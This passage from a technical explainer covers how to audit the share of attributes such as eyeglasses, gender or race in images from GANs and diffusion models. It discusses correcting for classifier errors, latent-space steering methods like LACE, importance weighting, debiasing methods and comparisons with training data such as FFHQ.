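| 1,000,000 | 500 | ± 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | ± 0.8 points |

With 500 such images, generating a hundred times as many faces barely helps the auditor. Checking the classifier on more faces without the attribute would help much more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a procedure for dividing a validation budget between the two classes to shorten the interval.

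Edwards and colleagues give a real example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people, and the corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error would have been about 1.6 points if they had treated the test's accuracies as exact.

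Dividing by s − f also makes the corrected count less precise when the labeller is weak. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the standard error grows in proportion to 1/(s − f), and that when s − f is about 0.44, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. If s − f is zero, the labeller reports the attribute equally often whether it is there or not, so no correction is possible.

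*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's simple formula for the interval performs poorly because it assumes errors follow a bell curve. A safer approach is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation thousands of times on randomly redrawn data and takes the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this 10,000 times, redrawing both the main sample and the classifier's accuracy on each run.

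### Whether accuracy carries over to generated images

All these intervals assume that the labeller is as accurate on generated faces as on the real ones used for validation. Teo and colleagues could check this with their hand-labelled sets. For gender in StyleGAN2's images, the ResNet-18's accuracies were 94.0% and 98.4%, close to its 94.7% and 98.3% on real photographs. Across their classifiers, attributes and GANs, accuracy on generated and real images differed by no more than about two percentage points.

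A two-point change made little difference to shares near 65%, but a change of that size in specificity moved the 4% attribute to 1.9% or 6.1%. The conditions were also favourable, because the validation photographs came from CelebA-HQ, the dataset both GANs had learned from. An auditor who has never seen the training data has to pick a substitute validation set, and Teo and colleagues warn that a set unlike the generated images can make the correction inaccurate.

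The auditor doesn't know the attribute's share, but the substitute doesn't need to match it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points when the validation and test data had different shares. Another method, which adjusted the labeller's scores directly, was off by up to 14 points in the same test.

Adding validation data does not fix a correction if the measured accuracies don't apply to the items being counted. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a difference between two conditions in a language-model evaluation and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. The correction assumed that accuracies measured on 288 audited items also applied to 300 others. A larger validation sample would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have depended on that assumption.

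The direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the generated images. The auditor can use these labels to estimate s and f on generated images, or to estimate the attribute's share without s and f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes prediction-powered inference, which takes the second approach. This method starts with the share that people found in the small labeled sample. It then adds the difference between the classifier's shares in the large and small samples, multiplied by a factor chosen to reduce the variance.

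Suppose people find eyeglasses on 17% of 500 generated faces, and the classifier detects them on 15% of those 500 and 16% of all 10,000. With a factor of one, the estimate is 17 + (16 − 15) = 18%. The human labels apply only to this generator, but an auditor can reuse s and f for another generator if she assumes they are the same for both.

### Choosing a labeller

Every correction treats some set of labels, usually human ones, as the truth. Their reliability depends on the attribute. Four crowd workers nearly always agreed on gender and black hair in Teo and colleagues' images, but the workers Maluleke and colleagues hired found race harder to label. A majority vote removes occasional mistakes, but not mistakes that all the workers tend to make.

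In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) had three non-experts label 10,000 GAN-generated faces and 1,500 CelebA photographs using the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale of six skin types based on how skin reacts to the sun. The annotators could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so the team merged them. A colour measurement taken from the skin pixels followed the scale on average, but the same value could belong to several types, so it could not replace the human labels. For larger audits, the team trained a classifier on a limited number of annotations and built statistical tests that account for its errors.

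The handling of unclear images also affects counts of rare attributes. Teo and colleagues discarded the 3% of GAN images that workers had marked as unidentifiable, and judged the effect insignificant. It probably was insignificant for gender, but if 4% of the remaining images and all of the discarded ones had a rare attribute, its real share would be 6.9%. Generators tend to draw rare things badly, so an auditor should report how many images were discarded.

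A trained classifier takes little compute to run, but its definitions come from one dataset's labels, and its accuracy varies widely by attribute. Averaged over the two classes, Teo and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored about 97% for gender on CelebA-HQ, 95% for baldness, 91% for smiling, 89% for "chubby" and 86% for "young". Lafargue and colleagues chose FairFace's classifier for gender and age because it was the most accurate they tried, although it sometimes detected faces in the background.

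CLIP needs no training for the task. It converts images and text into lists of numbers, and the auditor checks whether a face's numbers are closer to those for "A photo of a female" or "A photo of a male". For gender it beat all four trained classifiers, but that result doesn't extend to attributes in general. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, tested CLIP's scores on CelebA's attributes and found an average accuracy of 79.8%, which their improved scoring raised to 81.7%.

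Even these figures overstate how well CLIP counts attributes. For each attribute, Kim and colleagues selected as many top-scoring images as there were true examples, so the count was correct by design. An auditor wouldn't know the true number and would have to choose a cutoff. On average, only about 62% of the images selected with the improved scores had the attribute.

Newer vision-language models can look for any object or style that the auditor describes, but a total can hide their errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a language model used to label text made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out and changed the overall rate by only four points. On data with a different true rate, the same error rates could have had a much larger effect. The model's accuracy also varied between catalogues, so a single pooled figure would have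 been misleading. The people who checked its labels could see them, which may have made them more likely to agree. Anyone validating an image labeller can avoid this by hiding its labels from the human checkers.

### Finding attributes nobody listed

So far the auditor has known which attributes to count. *GELDA*, by Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan, automates that choice as well, using a language model to propose attributes and vision-language models to label them. The user supplies a short caption such as "a photo of a living room", and GPT-3.5 suggests ten categories, such as furniture or colour scheme, with five attributes in each. Because GPT-3.5's answers vary, GELDA repeats the questions several times and keeps the most frequent suggestions.

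The language model also classifies each category as concerning either objects or the whole image. For objects such as sofas, GELDA runs a detector called OWLv2 and counts the attribute as present if the detection score is above 0.3. For whole-image properties such as style, a second model, BLIP, scores the image against a caption for each of the five attributes and against the plain caption. GELDA records the attribute whose caption scores highest, or no attribute if none beats the plain caption.

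Kabra and colleagues found that coffee tables, sofas, area rugs and throw pillows were almost always present in 1,024 living rooms generated by Stable Diffusion XL, while fewer than 10% of the rooms had bookshelves or blinds. An auditor using a standard list of demographic attributes would not have checked for these. The labels were less convincing for flooring, where most images matched the plain caption better than any type of floor.

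They also compared 10,000 StyleGAN2 faces with FFHQ and concluded that the generator amplifies bias. Smiling, fair skin, brown hair and middle age were among the attributes that appeared at least ten percentage points more often in the generated faces. But they had sampled StyleGAN2 with truncation, which moved each code to 0.7 of its original distance from the average. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of truncation from what the generator learned. BLIP's errors, which GELDA does not correct, add further uncertainty.

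GELDA is better suited to suggesting attributes to investigate than to measuring them, and Kabra and colleagues recommend it as a complement to human annotators. Its list contains attributes that a language model associates with the caption, so it may omit those peculiar to one dataset. If the auditor tests fifty attributes using 95% intervals, two or three would appear to have shifted even if none had. She should check any surprising attribute on fresh images with a labeller she has validated.

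Kim and colleagues instead used BLIP to caption the training images and kept the most frequent words. An auditor without the training data could caption the outputs, but would miss anything the generator had failed to learn.

### Comparing single attributes and pairs

Someone who has a list of attributes, the training images and the outputs can compare the two sets of images attribute by attribute. Kim and colleagues proposed two measures that summarize this comparison. Both use a score for how strongly each image shows each attribute, so they need no yes-or-no cutoff. The score is CLIP's similarity between image and text, after subtracting the average image from the image and the average attribute description from the text.

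Single-attribute divergence (SaD) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of these scores in the training images with the distribution in the outputs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they diverge. SaD is the average of this value over all attributes. Paired-attribute divergence (PaD) applies the same calculation to the joint distribution of every pair of attributes.

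Kim and colleagues showed why pairs of attributes matter using three sets of 10,000 CelebA photographs. All three had the same numbers of men, women and people with eyeglasses, so an auditor who counted gender and eyeglasses separately would have found no difference between them. In sets A and B only men wore eyeglasses, and in set C only women did. SaD was almost the same between A and B (1.52) as between A and C (1.51), but the divergence for the pair "men and eyeglasses" was 5.68 between A and B and 251.34 between A and C.

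The same problem appears in real generators. Kim and colleagues compared eight models and settings on FFHQ, and ProjectedGAN had the worst PaD despite a competitive Fréchet inception distance. It produced babies with beards. They also found that raising the number of denoising steps in a latent diffusion model from 50 to 200 slightly improved the Fréchet distance but made SaD worse, partly because necklaces and earrings became too common. The number of steps therefore belongs on the auditor's list of settings to hold constant.

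Neither measure gives the share of faces with a given attribute. A SaD of 1.5 for eyeglasses does not show how many faces have them, or even whether there are too many or too few, so Kim and colleagues also report the difference in average score. They recommend using more than 50,000 images to estimate the distributions.

Counting pairs directly would give shares, but it makes the earlier difficulties worse. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and a pair can't be more common than its rarer attribute, so many pairs will be as vulnerable to false alarms as the 4% attribute. Labellers also do worse on combinations. When Teo and Cheung went from two categories to sixteen by combining gender, black hair, smiling and bangs, the average error in even their most robust balance score rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 on a scale from zero to one.

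## Steering the latent code to examine chosen attributes

Counting works badly for rare attributes and combinations because few random images contain them. If one generated face in a thousand has an eyepatch, 10,000 random latent codes will produce about ten. If seven of those ten are men, the true share of men among the generator's eyepatch wearers could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. With controllable latent sampling, the auditor picks codes that produce eyepatches, so she can generate a thousand such faces instead of ten. She can use them to see who wears eyepatches in the generator's images, but not to measure how common eyepatches are, which she would need to know to estimate their share of the training data.

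### How LACE chooses codes

*Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (Nie, Vahdat and Anandkumar, 2021) describes LACE, a method that steers a trained generator without retraining it and requires training only a classifier. For faces, the paper uses a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and 10,000 of its latent codes whose images already had labels for eyeglasses, gender, smiling, age and other attributes. The classifier, a small network, took about two minutes to learn to predict the labels from the codes.

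LACE then assigns every code z an energy, a number that is low when the code suits the request:

E(z, c) = E(c₁ | g(z)) + … + E(cₙ | g(z)) + ½‖z‖²

Here c is the list of requested attributes and g(z) is the image, or an intermediate stage of it. For a yes-or-no attribute, each classifier term is −log P(cᵢ | g(z)). If eyeglasses are requested, a code adds 0.01 to the energy when the classifier gives them a probability of 99%, and 4.6 when it gives them 1%. For a numerical attribute such as age, the term grows with the square of the gap between the requested and predicted values. The last term is half the squared length of the code. Ordinary codes come from a normal distribution with density proportional to exp(−½‖z‖²), so this term penalises codes that the generator would rarely receive.

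The probability of choosing a code is proportional to exp(−E). For a single yes-or-no attribute this gives

p(z | c) ∝ exp(−½‖z‖²) × P(c | g(z)).

An auditor could get the same distribution by drawing ordinary codes and keeping each one with probability P(c | g(z)). But for a rare attribute she would throw away nearly every code, so LACE moves codes towards low energy instead. The derivation of the distribution follows *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (Che, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which used a GAN's own discriminator in place of an attribute classifier to make the images more realistic.

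One way to move them is Langevin dynamics, which repeats a small downhill step and adds random noise:

z ← z − (η/2) ∇E(z, c) + noise with variance η.

The distribution of the codes converges to the target distribution as the steps become smaller and more numerous. Nie and colleagues took 100 steps with η = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of what the formula requires. They acknowledge that this makes the sampler biased.

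Their other sampler starts from a random code and solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), running t from 1 back to 0:

dz = ½ β(t) ∇[E(c₁ | g(z)) + … + E(cₙ | g(z))] dt,

where β(t) is a preset rate of movement. Because time runs backwards, the code moves downhill on the classifier terms. The length term has dropped out because the diffusion process behind the equation leaves a normal distribution unchanged.

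This equation is also approximate, because Nie and colleagues assume that one classifier works for every t. An exact version would need a classifier that predicts the final face's attributes from a noisy version of its code. At t = 1, almost nothing of the final code is left, so such a classifier could do no better than output the overall share of faces with eyeglasses.

Their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, suggest how much the approximations matter. They requested every class equally often, so an exact sampler should roughly reproduce the generator's ordinary output. That output has a Fréchet distance of about 2.9 from the real photographs.

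| Sampler | Images of the requested class | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor-corrector (a slower, noisier method) | 75% | 3.0 |
| Langevin, default settings | 94% | 4.3 |
| ODE, default settings | 97% | 6.6 |
| Langevin, tuned for accuracy | 99% | 14.4 |

The settings that most reliably produce the requested attributes also distort the images most. On faces, the distortion depended on which attributes were requested. Steering for eyeglasses left the distance at 20.9, the same as without steering, while steering for gender, smiling and age together raised it to 24.5. These distances are high because they come from only 1,000 images.

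### Combining requests

Because the energy is a sum, an auditor can combine classifiers she trained separately. Nie and colleagues give three rules, with E₁ and E₂ standing for the classifier terms of two attributes:

- AND: E₁ + E₂ + ½‖z‖²
- OR: −log(exp(b − E₁) + exp(−E₂)) + ½‖z‖²
- NOT (the first attribute without the second): E₁ − aE₂ + ½‖z‖²

AND multiplies the two probabilities, which is correct if the classifiers' errors are unrelated for a given image. The other two rules have adjustable settings, a and b, and do not follow ordinary probability. In the published examples, b is the logarithm of 20, so the OR rule weights codes by 20P₁ + P₂. A code that meets only the first condition is then 20 times as likely to be chosen as an equally common code that meets only the second. If the auditor requested "eyeglasses or facing forward" and counted the faces with eyeglasses, her result would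 depend heavily on that 20.

For NOT, the weight is P₁/P₂ᵃ, whereas an exact rule would use P₁(1 − P₂). OR and NOT are useful for making pictures, but an auditor who wants to measure shares should use AND, and request "without eyeglasses" by setting the eyeglasses attribute to "no".

### What steering hides and what it shows

Written out in full, the target distribution has a denominator:

p(z | c) = p(z) P(c | g(z)) / p(c), where p(c) is the average of P(c | g(z)) over ordinary random codes.

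If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, p(c) is the share of the generator's outputs that have the attribute. In the version that keeps or discards codes, p(c) is the fraction of codes it keeps, which Che and colleagues prove in a short lemma. Neither of LACE's samplers calculates p(c), because they use only the slope of the energy, and dividing a probability by a constant such as p(c) doesn't change that slope.

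Suppose the auditor's 10,000 ordinary faces, 1,800 of them with eyeglasses, divide as follows.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 1,260 | 540 | 1,800 |
| No eyeglasses | 3,690 | 4,510 | 8,200 |
| Total | 4,950 | 5,050 | 10,000 |

If the auditor steers towards eyeglasses with an exact sampler, every face has them and 70% are men, compared with 49.5% of faces generated without steering. The 70% is a conditional share, the share of one attribute among images that have another. The difference shows that the generator associates eyeglasses with men.

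Suppose a second generator puts eyeglasses on only 200 faces in 10,000, and 140 of those are men. Steering it towards eyeglasses also gives 100% eyeglasses and 70% men. The steered images from the two generators could be indistinguishable, although the first produces eyeglasses nine times as often without steering.

Steering towards gender instead preserves some information about eyeglasses. In the first generator, the auditor would find them on 25.5% of men and 10.7% of women. To combine these into an overall share, she needs the share of men, which steering towards gender discards. She could calculate it using the run steered towards eyeglasses, since the overall ratio of men to women is (70/30) × (10.7/25.5), or 0.98. But any bias in the samplers would also affect this result, and counting eyeglasses on ordinary faces is far simpler.

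She can also use the ordinary faces to check the sampler. Among the 1,800 with eyeglasses, 70% are men, plus or minus two percentage points. If 60% of her steered faces are men, the steering has changed the proportion of men, and she shouldn't trust it for rarer attributes, which she can't check this way.

The classifier can cause the same problem. In *Generative Visual Prompt*, Wu, Motamed and colleagues avoided using one of their balancing methods with classifiers trained on CelebA, because such classifiers confuse attributes that tend to occur together. If an eyeglasses classifier responds partly to short hair, steering with it will select too many men.

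Steering can also exaggerate the chosen attribute. Nie and colleagues added a "temperature" setting that controls how sharp the classifier's probabilities are. Lowering it gave the faces heavier beards, even though the training labels recorded only whether a beard was present. An auditor who wants typical bearded faces therefore has to leave such settings unchanged.

### A share near one in a thousand

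To estimate the share of eyepatches from ordinary codes to within a tenth of its value, an auditor would need about 384,000 images. Importance weighting can reduce that number. She draws codes from a different distribution q, in which eyepatches are common, and corrects for this by weighting each code by how much less or more often it would have occurred naturally:

share = average of [p(z) / q(z)] × h(z),

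where h(z) is 1 if the image has an eyepatch and 0 if it doesn't.

The auditor must know q(z) for every code she draws. LACE doesn't provide it, because the chance that a hundred noisy steps will end at a particular code is hard to calculate. But Wu and colleagues train an invertible network that converts ordinary random codes into steered ones. Each steered code comes from exactly one ordinary code, so its probability can be calculated with a formula.

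A worked example can use a simpler q. Suppose the auditor finds a direction in the space of codes along which eyepatches become common. Ordinary codes are normally distributed along every direction, so she knows without generating any images that 0.2% of them lie more than 2.88 standard deviations out along this one. She samples 5,000 codes from this outer region and 5,000 from everywhere else. Each code from the outer region has weight 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and every other code has weight 0.998/0.5 = 1.996.

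She finds eyepatches on 2,400 of the outer faces and on none of the others. The estimate is 2,400 × 0.004 / 10,000, or 0.096%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.003 percentage points.

That interval is too optimistic, because it is valid only if there are no eyepatches outside the region. Finding none in 5,000 images rules out only rates above about 0.06%, so the true total could be nearly 0.16%. Ten eyepatches among 10,000 ordinary faces would have given her a range of 0.05% to 0.18%, so importance weighting has raised the lower limit a lot but reduced the upper one only slightly. To lower the upper limit further, she has to generate more images from the rest of the space, where eyepatches are rare or absent.

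Labelling errors also matter most outside the region. If a labeller wrongly labels one face in a thousand as having an eyepatch, it would flag about five of the 5,000 faces there, and their large weights would add 0.1 points to the estimate, doubling it. She can find these errors by checking the flagged images by eye, since there are so few.

### Whether steering uncovers bias in the data

In their section on broader impact, Nie and colleagues write that LACE "can be used to discover and proactively reduce unknown biases in existing generators." This claim covers only generators, not their training data, and none of their experiments tests it. They measured how often the images had the requested attributes, how good the images looked, how fast the method ran, and whether editing one attribute changed others. They did not steer towards one attribute and compare the shares of the other attributes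 with those in FFHQ.

The appendix reports that FFHQ has at least five times as many faces without eyeglasses as with them, and at least three times as many smiling faces as unsmiling ones. But Nie and colleagues did not obtain these figures by steering. They needed them to measure image quality fairly, because requesting every combination equally often would have produced faces unlike FFHQ's overall mix. They drew the requested combinations from a training set instead, so the share of each attribute in the steered images came from the requests.

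A generator can produce combinations of attributes that were missing from its training data, so a convincing image of a rare combination doesn't show that the training data contained one. Nie and colleagues steered a generator towards unsmiling, bearded fifteen-year-olds in eyeglasses because the training set had no such faces. A classifier found eyeglasses on 98.2% of the results, compared with 69.4% for StyleFlow, an earlier steering method. For unsmiling ten-year-old girls in eyeglasses, another combination missing from the training set, their method's figure was 93.9%. The generator had apparently learned beards, youth and eyeglasses from different photographs, and the sampler found codes that combine them.

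This experiment has weaknesses. The accuracies reported for these faces cover eyeglasses and smiling, but not beards or age, the attributes that make the first combination strange. The classifier that checked the images was fine-tuned on the same 10,000 labelled faces used to train the steering classifier, so both could make the same mistakes. Nie and colleagues also don't specify whether "the training set" means FFHQ or those 10,000 generated faces.

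If it means FFHQ, the generator can produce combinations that were not in its training data. If it means the generated faces, the combination was too rare to appear among 10,000 outputs, and FFHQ could still contain a few examples. In either case, an auditor can't treat a steered image as evidence that matching photographs were in FFHQ.

If steering fails to produce an attribute, the result is as ambiguous as a count of zero, because the training data may still have contained that attribute. Che and colleagues point out that if a generator has dropped a kind of image altogether, choosing different codes can't bring it back.

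In the clearest example of steering that revealed a bias, Wu and colleagues traced the bias to the steering model. They used CLIP to steer a StyleGAN2 face generator with the text "a photo of a person without makeup", and 81.6% of the faces were women. They argue that most of the faces should have been men if the result had reflected the photographs, because men are less likely to wear makeup. They suggest that captions mention a lack of makeup mainly when the person is a woman, and that CLIP learned this pattern from its training captions. They didn't search those captions to test the explanation, but an auditor who had attributed the imbalance to the generator's training data would probably have been wrong.

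LACE's face experiments also use truncation by default, at a setting of 0.7, and truncation changes attribute shares even without steering. An auditor who adopts the published settings should at least turn truncation off before comparing conditional shares with anything.

### Balancing the outputs, and what the correction measures

Developers use steering more often to equalise groups than to study them. For example, they may correct a generator until it produces equal numbers of faces with and without eyeglasses. Whether the size of that correction measures the original skew depends on the method.

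If the developer only reweights ordinary codes, the weight needed to reach a target share contains the same information as the original count. For example, raising eyeglasses from 18% to 50% of outputs means giving the codes that produce them 82/18, or about 4.6, times the weight of the others. This factor is the inverse of the odds of eyeglasses in the original outputs. Wu and colleagues generalise the calculation to any target shares by choosing the distribution that meets the target and stays as close as possible to the generator's own.

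Doubling the calculated coefficient to balance gender in the "without makeup" faces reduced the share of women from 81.6% to 49.3%. With a confident gender classifier, exact reweighting at double strength should have overshot and left women at about 18%. The network that approximates the new distribution evidently applied less correction than the formula specified, so the coefficient is not a reliable measure of the skew.

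Tan and colleagues call their method latent distribution shifting. It starts with 50,000 ordinary images, which a classifier scores for an attribute such as eyeglasses. The codes with the top 2% and bottom 2% of scores serve as clear examples with and without the attribute, and a linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates them. To give any code z the attribute, the method moves it straight to the boundary and then a fixed distance beyond:

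z_edit = z − (n·z)n + αn,

where n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary and α is 3, or −3 to remove the attribute. With several attributes, the method repeats the move for each one.

For each combination of attributes, Tan and colleagues' method produces 2,500 edited codes and discards those whose images fail a classifier check. It then fits a mixture of ten bell-shaped distributions to the remaining codes. A developer can draw any number of new codes from each combination's mixture, and drawing equally from all of them balances the output. For age and eyeglasses together, this cut the imbalance score from 0.41 to 0.008. When Tan and colleagues skipped the editing and only sorted ordinary codes into groups, the score fell only to 0.05. They attribute the difference to the rare groups, for which editing supplies more varied codes.

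The distance a code has to move is a poor measure of how common the attribute is. Every code ends up equally far past the boundary, whether the attribute is common or rare. Codes start at different distances from the boundary, but the boundary is set using equal numbers of extreme examples, so it may not lie where ordinary faces change from one label to the other. For very rare attributes, the boundary itself is doubtful. If only one face in a thousand has an eyepatch, at least 950 of the 1,000 images in the top 2% of 50,000 lack one. The useful number for an audit is how many of the 50,000 images have eyeglasses before any codes are shifted.

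Moving codes in straight lines assumes that each attribute corresponds to a direction. Gerych, Hickey and colleagues avoid this assumption in *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes*. They seek a "fair noise distribution" of codes, from which the generator produces every group equally often. They draw ordinary codes, classify the resulting images and sort the codes into groups until each group is full. They then train a second network to produce new codes like the collected ones.

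The collecting stage measures the original skew. Collecting 1,000 codes for a group takes about 5,600 draws if the group's share is 18%, and about a million if it is 0.1%. A developer who logs this stage can divide the number of codes collected by the number drawn to get the group's measured share, just as in an ordinary count.

Gerych and colleagues also correct for labelling errors, using the shares of flagged and unflagged images that really have the attribute instead of the usual detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose that 90% of the faces flagged for eyeglasses really have them, and so do 5% of the unflagged faces. If a sample takes equal numbers from both groups, 47.5% of its faces will have eyeglasses. Taking 53% from the flagged group raises that to about 50%. Both error rates depend on how common eyeglasses are, so a developer can't copy them from another dataset unchanged. Gerych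 and colleagues adjust them by assuming that only the group shares differ between the datasets.

They tested the finished method on several generators, measuring imbalance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares. For perceived race in a GAN trained on celebrity photographs, the divergence fell from 0.68 to 0.41, and white faces remained over-represented. Five other methods applied to the same generator left it between 0.49 and 0.62. For three age groups in a diffusion model, the divergence fell from 0.411 to 0.130, while editing codes along straight lines raised it to 0.525. The imbalance that remains after correction therefore depends on both the method and the generator. Like SaD, the divergence doesn't give any group's share.

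### Comparing two generators

The methods so far require the auditor to name the attribute. *Cross-GAN Auditing* (Olson, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two generators without a list of attributes. One is a reference that the auditor knows well, and the other is the "client" under examination. The method sorts attributes into those that both generators can produce, those that are new in the client, and those that the client lacks.

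Codes from two separately trained GANs aren't comparable, because the same numbers produce unrelated faces. Olson and colleagues therefore move codes in each GAN along a trial direction and compare how the images change, using a separate image-recognition network to describe the changes. Training adjusts the directions until each one has a distinct effect and paired directions, which represent the shared attributes, have similar effects in both GANs. To find an attribute that the client GAN lacks, they look for a direction in the reference GAN that leads to images the client would be unlikely to produce. Swapping the two GANs finds new attributes, which the client has and the reference lacks.

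They tested this on seven client GANs, each trained on CelebA after they had removed every photograph with certain attributes, such as hats, beards or eyeglasses, so they knew the correct answers and could score the results. A removed attribute scores 1 if it changes most along some "missing" direction, one half if it comes second, one third if third, and so on. The average was 0.41, between the scores for second and third place, compared with 0.30 for the best of five alternatives.

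An auditor can use this method to get ideas about what to check. All seven tests involved complete removal, so they don't show whether the method would detect a drop in eyeglasses from 20% of the photographs to 10%. The experiments also fixed the number of missing attributes at four. An auditor who used that setting would get four "missing" directions even if the two training sets were identical. Olson and colleagues caution that the method may not find every important attribute.

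One of their findings supports the doubts about rare combinations. They compared a GAN trained on CelebA, which consists of photographs of people, with one trained on painted and sculpted portraits, and found a direction in both that made faces look like sketches. An auditor who took that direction in the CelebA GAN as evidence of drawings in the training data would have been misled.

### Steering diffusion models

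The argument behind LACE applies to any generator that turns random numbers into images by a fixed rule. The original diffusion procedure adds fresh noise during sampling, so it doesn't meet this condition if the code is only the starting noise. Gerych and colleagues therefore used DDIM, a sampling procedure that leaves out the later noise, so that each starting code gives one image.

*Outsourced diffusion sampling* (2025) instead treats all the noise used during generation as one long code. For a latent diffusion model, which generates a compressed image and then decodes it, this code includes the starting noise, the noise from every step and the noise used in decoding. The code is many times longer than a GAN's, but the target distribution is the same as LACE's. It weights each code by its ordinary probability multiplied by the probability that its image meets the condition. The method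 trains a second diffusion model to sample from this distribution, using the formula and no example codes. Once trained, this model can produce new codes without a fresh search for each image.

*Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) extends the approach to generators whose codes are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary instead of continuous numbers. LACE's samplers can't be applied directly to such codes because there is no slope to follow from one token to the next. The newer method doesn't need a slope through the generator or the probability of the finished image.

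An auditor could use either method to examine conditional shares in these newer models. Both methods learn from a target known only up to a constant, which is again the output share of the requested attribute. She still has to estimate that share by drawing ordinary codes and counting the outputs that have the attribute, or by using importance weights.

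## Experiments on models with known training data

Researchers who have the training images can test the third premise, that an attribute is as common in a generator's outputs as in its training data, by counting the attribute in both. Several groups have done this for faces, with different results. Tan and colleagues found a generator's outputs more imbalanced than its training data, Maluleke and colleagues found the balance unchanged, and Teo and colleagues found the outputs of two generators less imbalanced than their training data.

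### StyleGAN2 against FFHQ

Tan and colleagues made their comparison before balancing the outputs by latent distribution shifting. They drew 10,000 faces from the released StyleGAN2 and labelled them with classifiers trained on other collections: CelebA for attributes such as age and eyeglasses, and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs, for race. They then reported how far each attribute was from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no attribute with share p, this is

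D = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero at 50% and about 0.69 when every image is the same. For eyeglasses it was 0.191 in FFHQ and 0.246 in the outputs. Solving for p gives shares of 20.1% and 16.5%. The other divergences convert in the same way.

| Smaller group | FFHQ | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| With eyeglasses | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Less common age group | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Less common gender | 49.9% | 46.8% |
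| Smiling or not, whichever is rarer | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Black | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Asian | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| Not white | 35.6% | 33.3% |

These shares assume natural logarithms, though the paper doesn't specify the base. With base 2, the share of faces with eyeglasses would fall from 24.9% to 21.7%, a drop of similar size. Natural logarithms fit the other evidence on FFHQ better, since base 2 would put Black faces at 8.6% of the dataset and the annotators hired by Maluleke and colleagues found 4%. The divergence is also the same for shares of 20% and 80%, so it can't show whether the smaller group in the data is still smaller in the outputs. There is little doubt that it is for eyeglasses, but for gender and smiling, where FFHQ is nearly even, the smaller group could have become the larger one.

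All seven attributes moved away from an even split by more than chance can explain. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval around 16.5% is only 0.7 points either side. Smiling moved furthest, but its labels are the most doubtful. This classifier labels about half of the faces in FFHQ as smiling, while Nie and colleagues reported at least three smiling faces for every unsmiling one. The two sets of labels must be based on very different thresholds for what counts as a smile.

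Tan and colleagues add that the imbalance becomes "much more severe" when they consider several attributes at once. Part of this is arithmetic, because the divergence of a pair of attributes from an even four-way split is the sum of the two single divergences plus the pair's mutual information, which measures how strongly the attributes go together. For age and gender, the pair's divergence rose from 0.093 in the data to 0.121 in the outputs, but the mutual information was about 0.06 in both. For gender and eyeglasses, it was about 0.03 in both. In these two pairs, the generator skewed each attribute a little further without tying them more closely together. For age and eyeglasses, however, the mutual information rose from 0.074 to 0.103.

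### Choosing the mix before training

Maluleke and colleagues varied the training shares, whereas FFHQ offers only one share per attribute. They drew three sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, with 80%, 50% and 20% Black faces and the rest white, and trained a separate StyleGAN2-ADA (a version of StyleGAN2 adapted to small datasets) on each. Crowd workers then labelled 1,000 generated faces from each model. For all three models, the training share lay inside the 95% interval around the output share, and the same held for a model trained on FFHQ.

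Varying the training share across a range of 60 points moved the output share with it, which is strong evidence that output counts track the training data but weaker evidence that they match it exactly. With 1,000 labelled faces, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way at a share of 20% and 3.1 points at 50%. The margins here are a little wider because the team left out faces that workers put in neither group. A real shift of two points would usually have gone unnoticed, and the fall in Black faces that the FFHQ divergences imply, from 2.5% to 1.8%, would have been undetectable.

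Teo and colleagues got their opposite result with StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, both trained on CelebA-HQ. They measured gender, smiling, baldness, youth and several other attributes with a ResNet-18, applied CLEAM's correction for labelling errors, and found both generators less biased than the dataset. The intervals for the two generators overlapped, although StyleSwin uses a newer type of network and makes better-looking faces. They show the dataset's shares only as bars in a chart and don't test the difference.

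A correction that is slightly too small could produce the same pattern. Suppose a classifier is 86% accurate on both classes of real photographs, about as accurate as theirs was for "young", but 84% accurate on generated ones. If 80% of the outputs have the attribute, the classifier labels 70.4% as having it. The correction, which assumes 86% accuracy, raises this to 78.3%, so the generator looks 1.7 points more balanced than it is. A two-point difference in accuracy is within the range they observed for gender and black hair. For gender, which they could check against hand labels, the corrected share was 0.4 points too low for StyleGAN2 and 0.8 points too low for StyleSwin.

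### Diffusion models on faces and clothes

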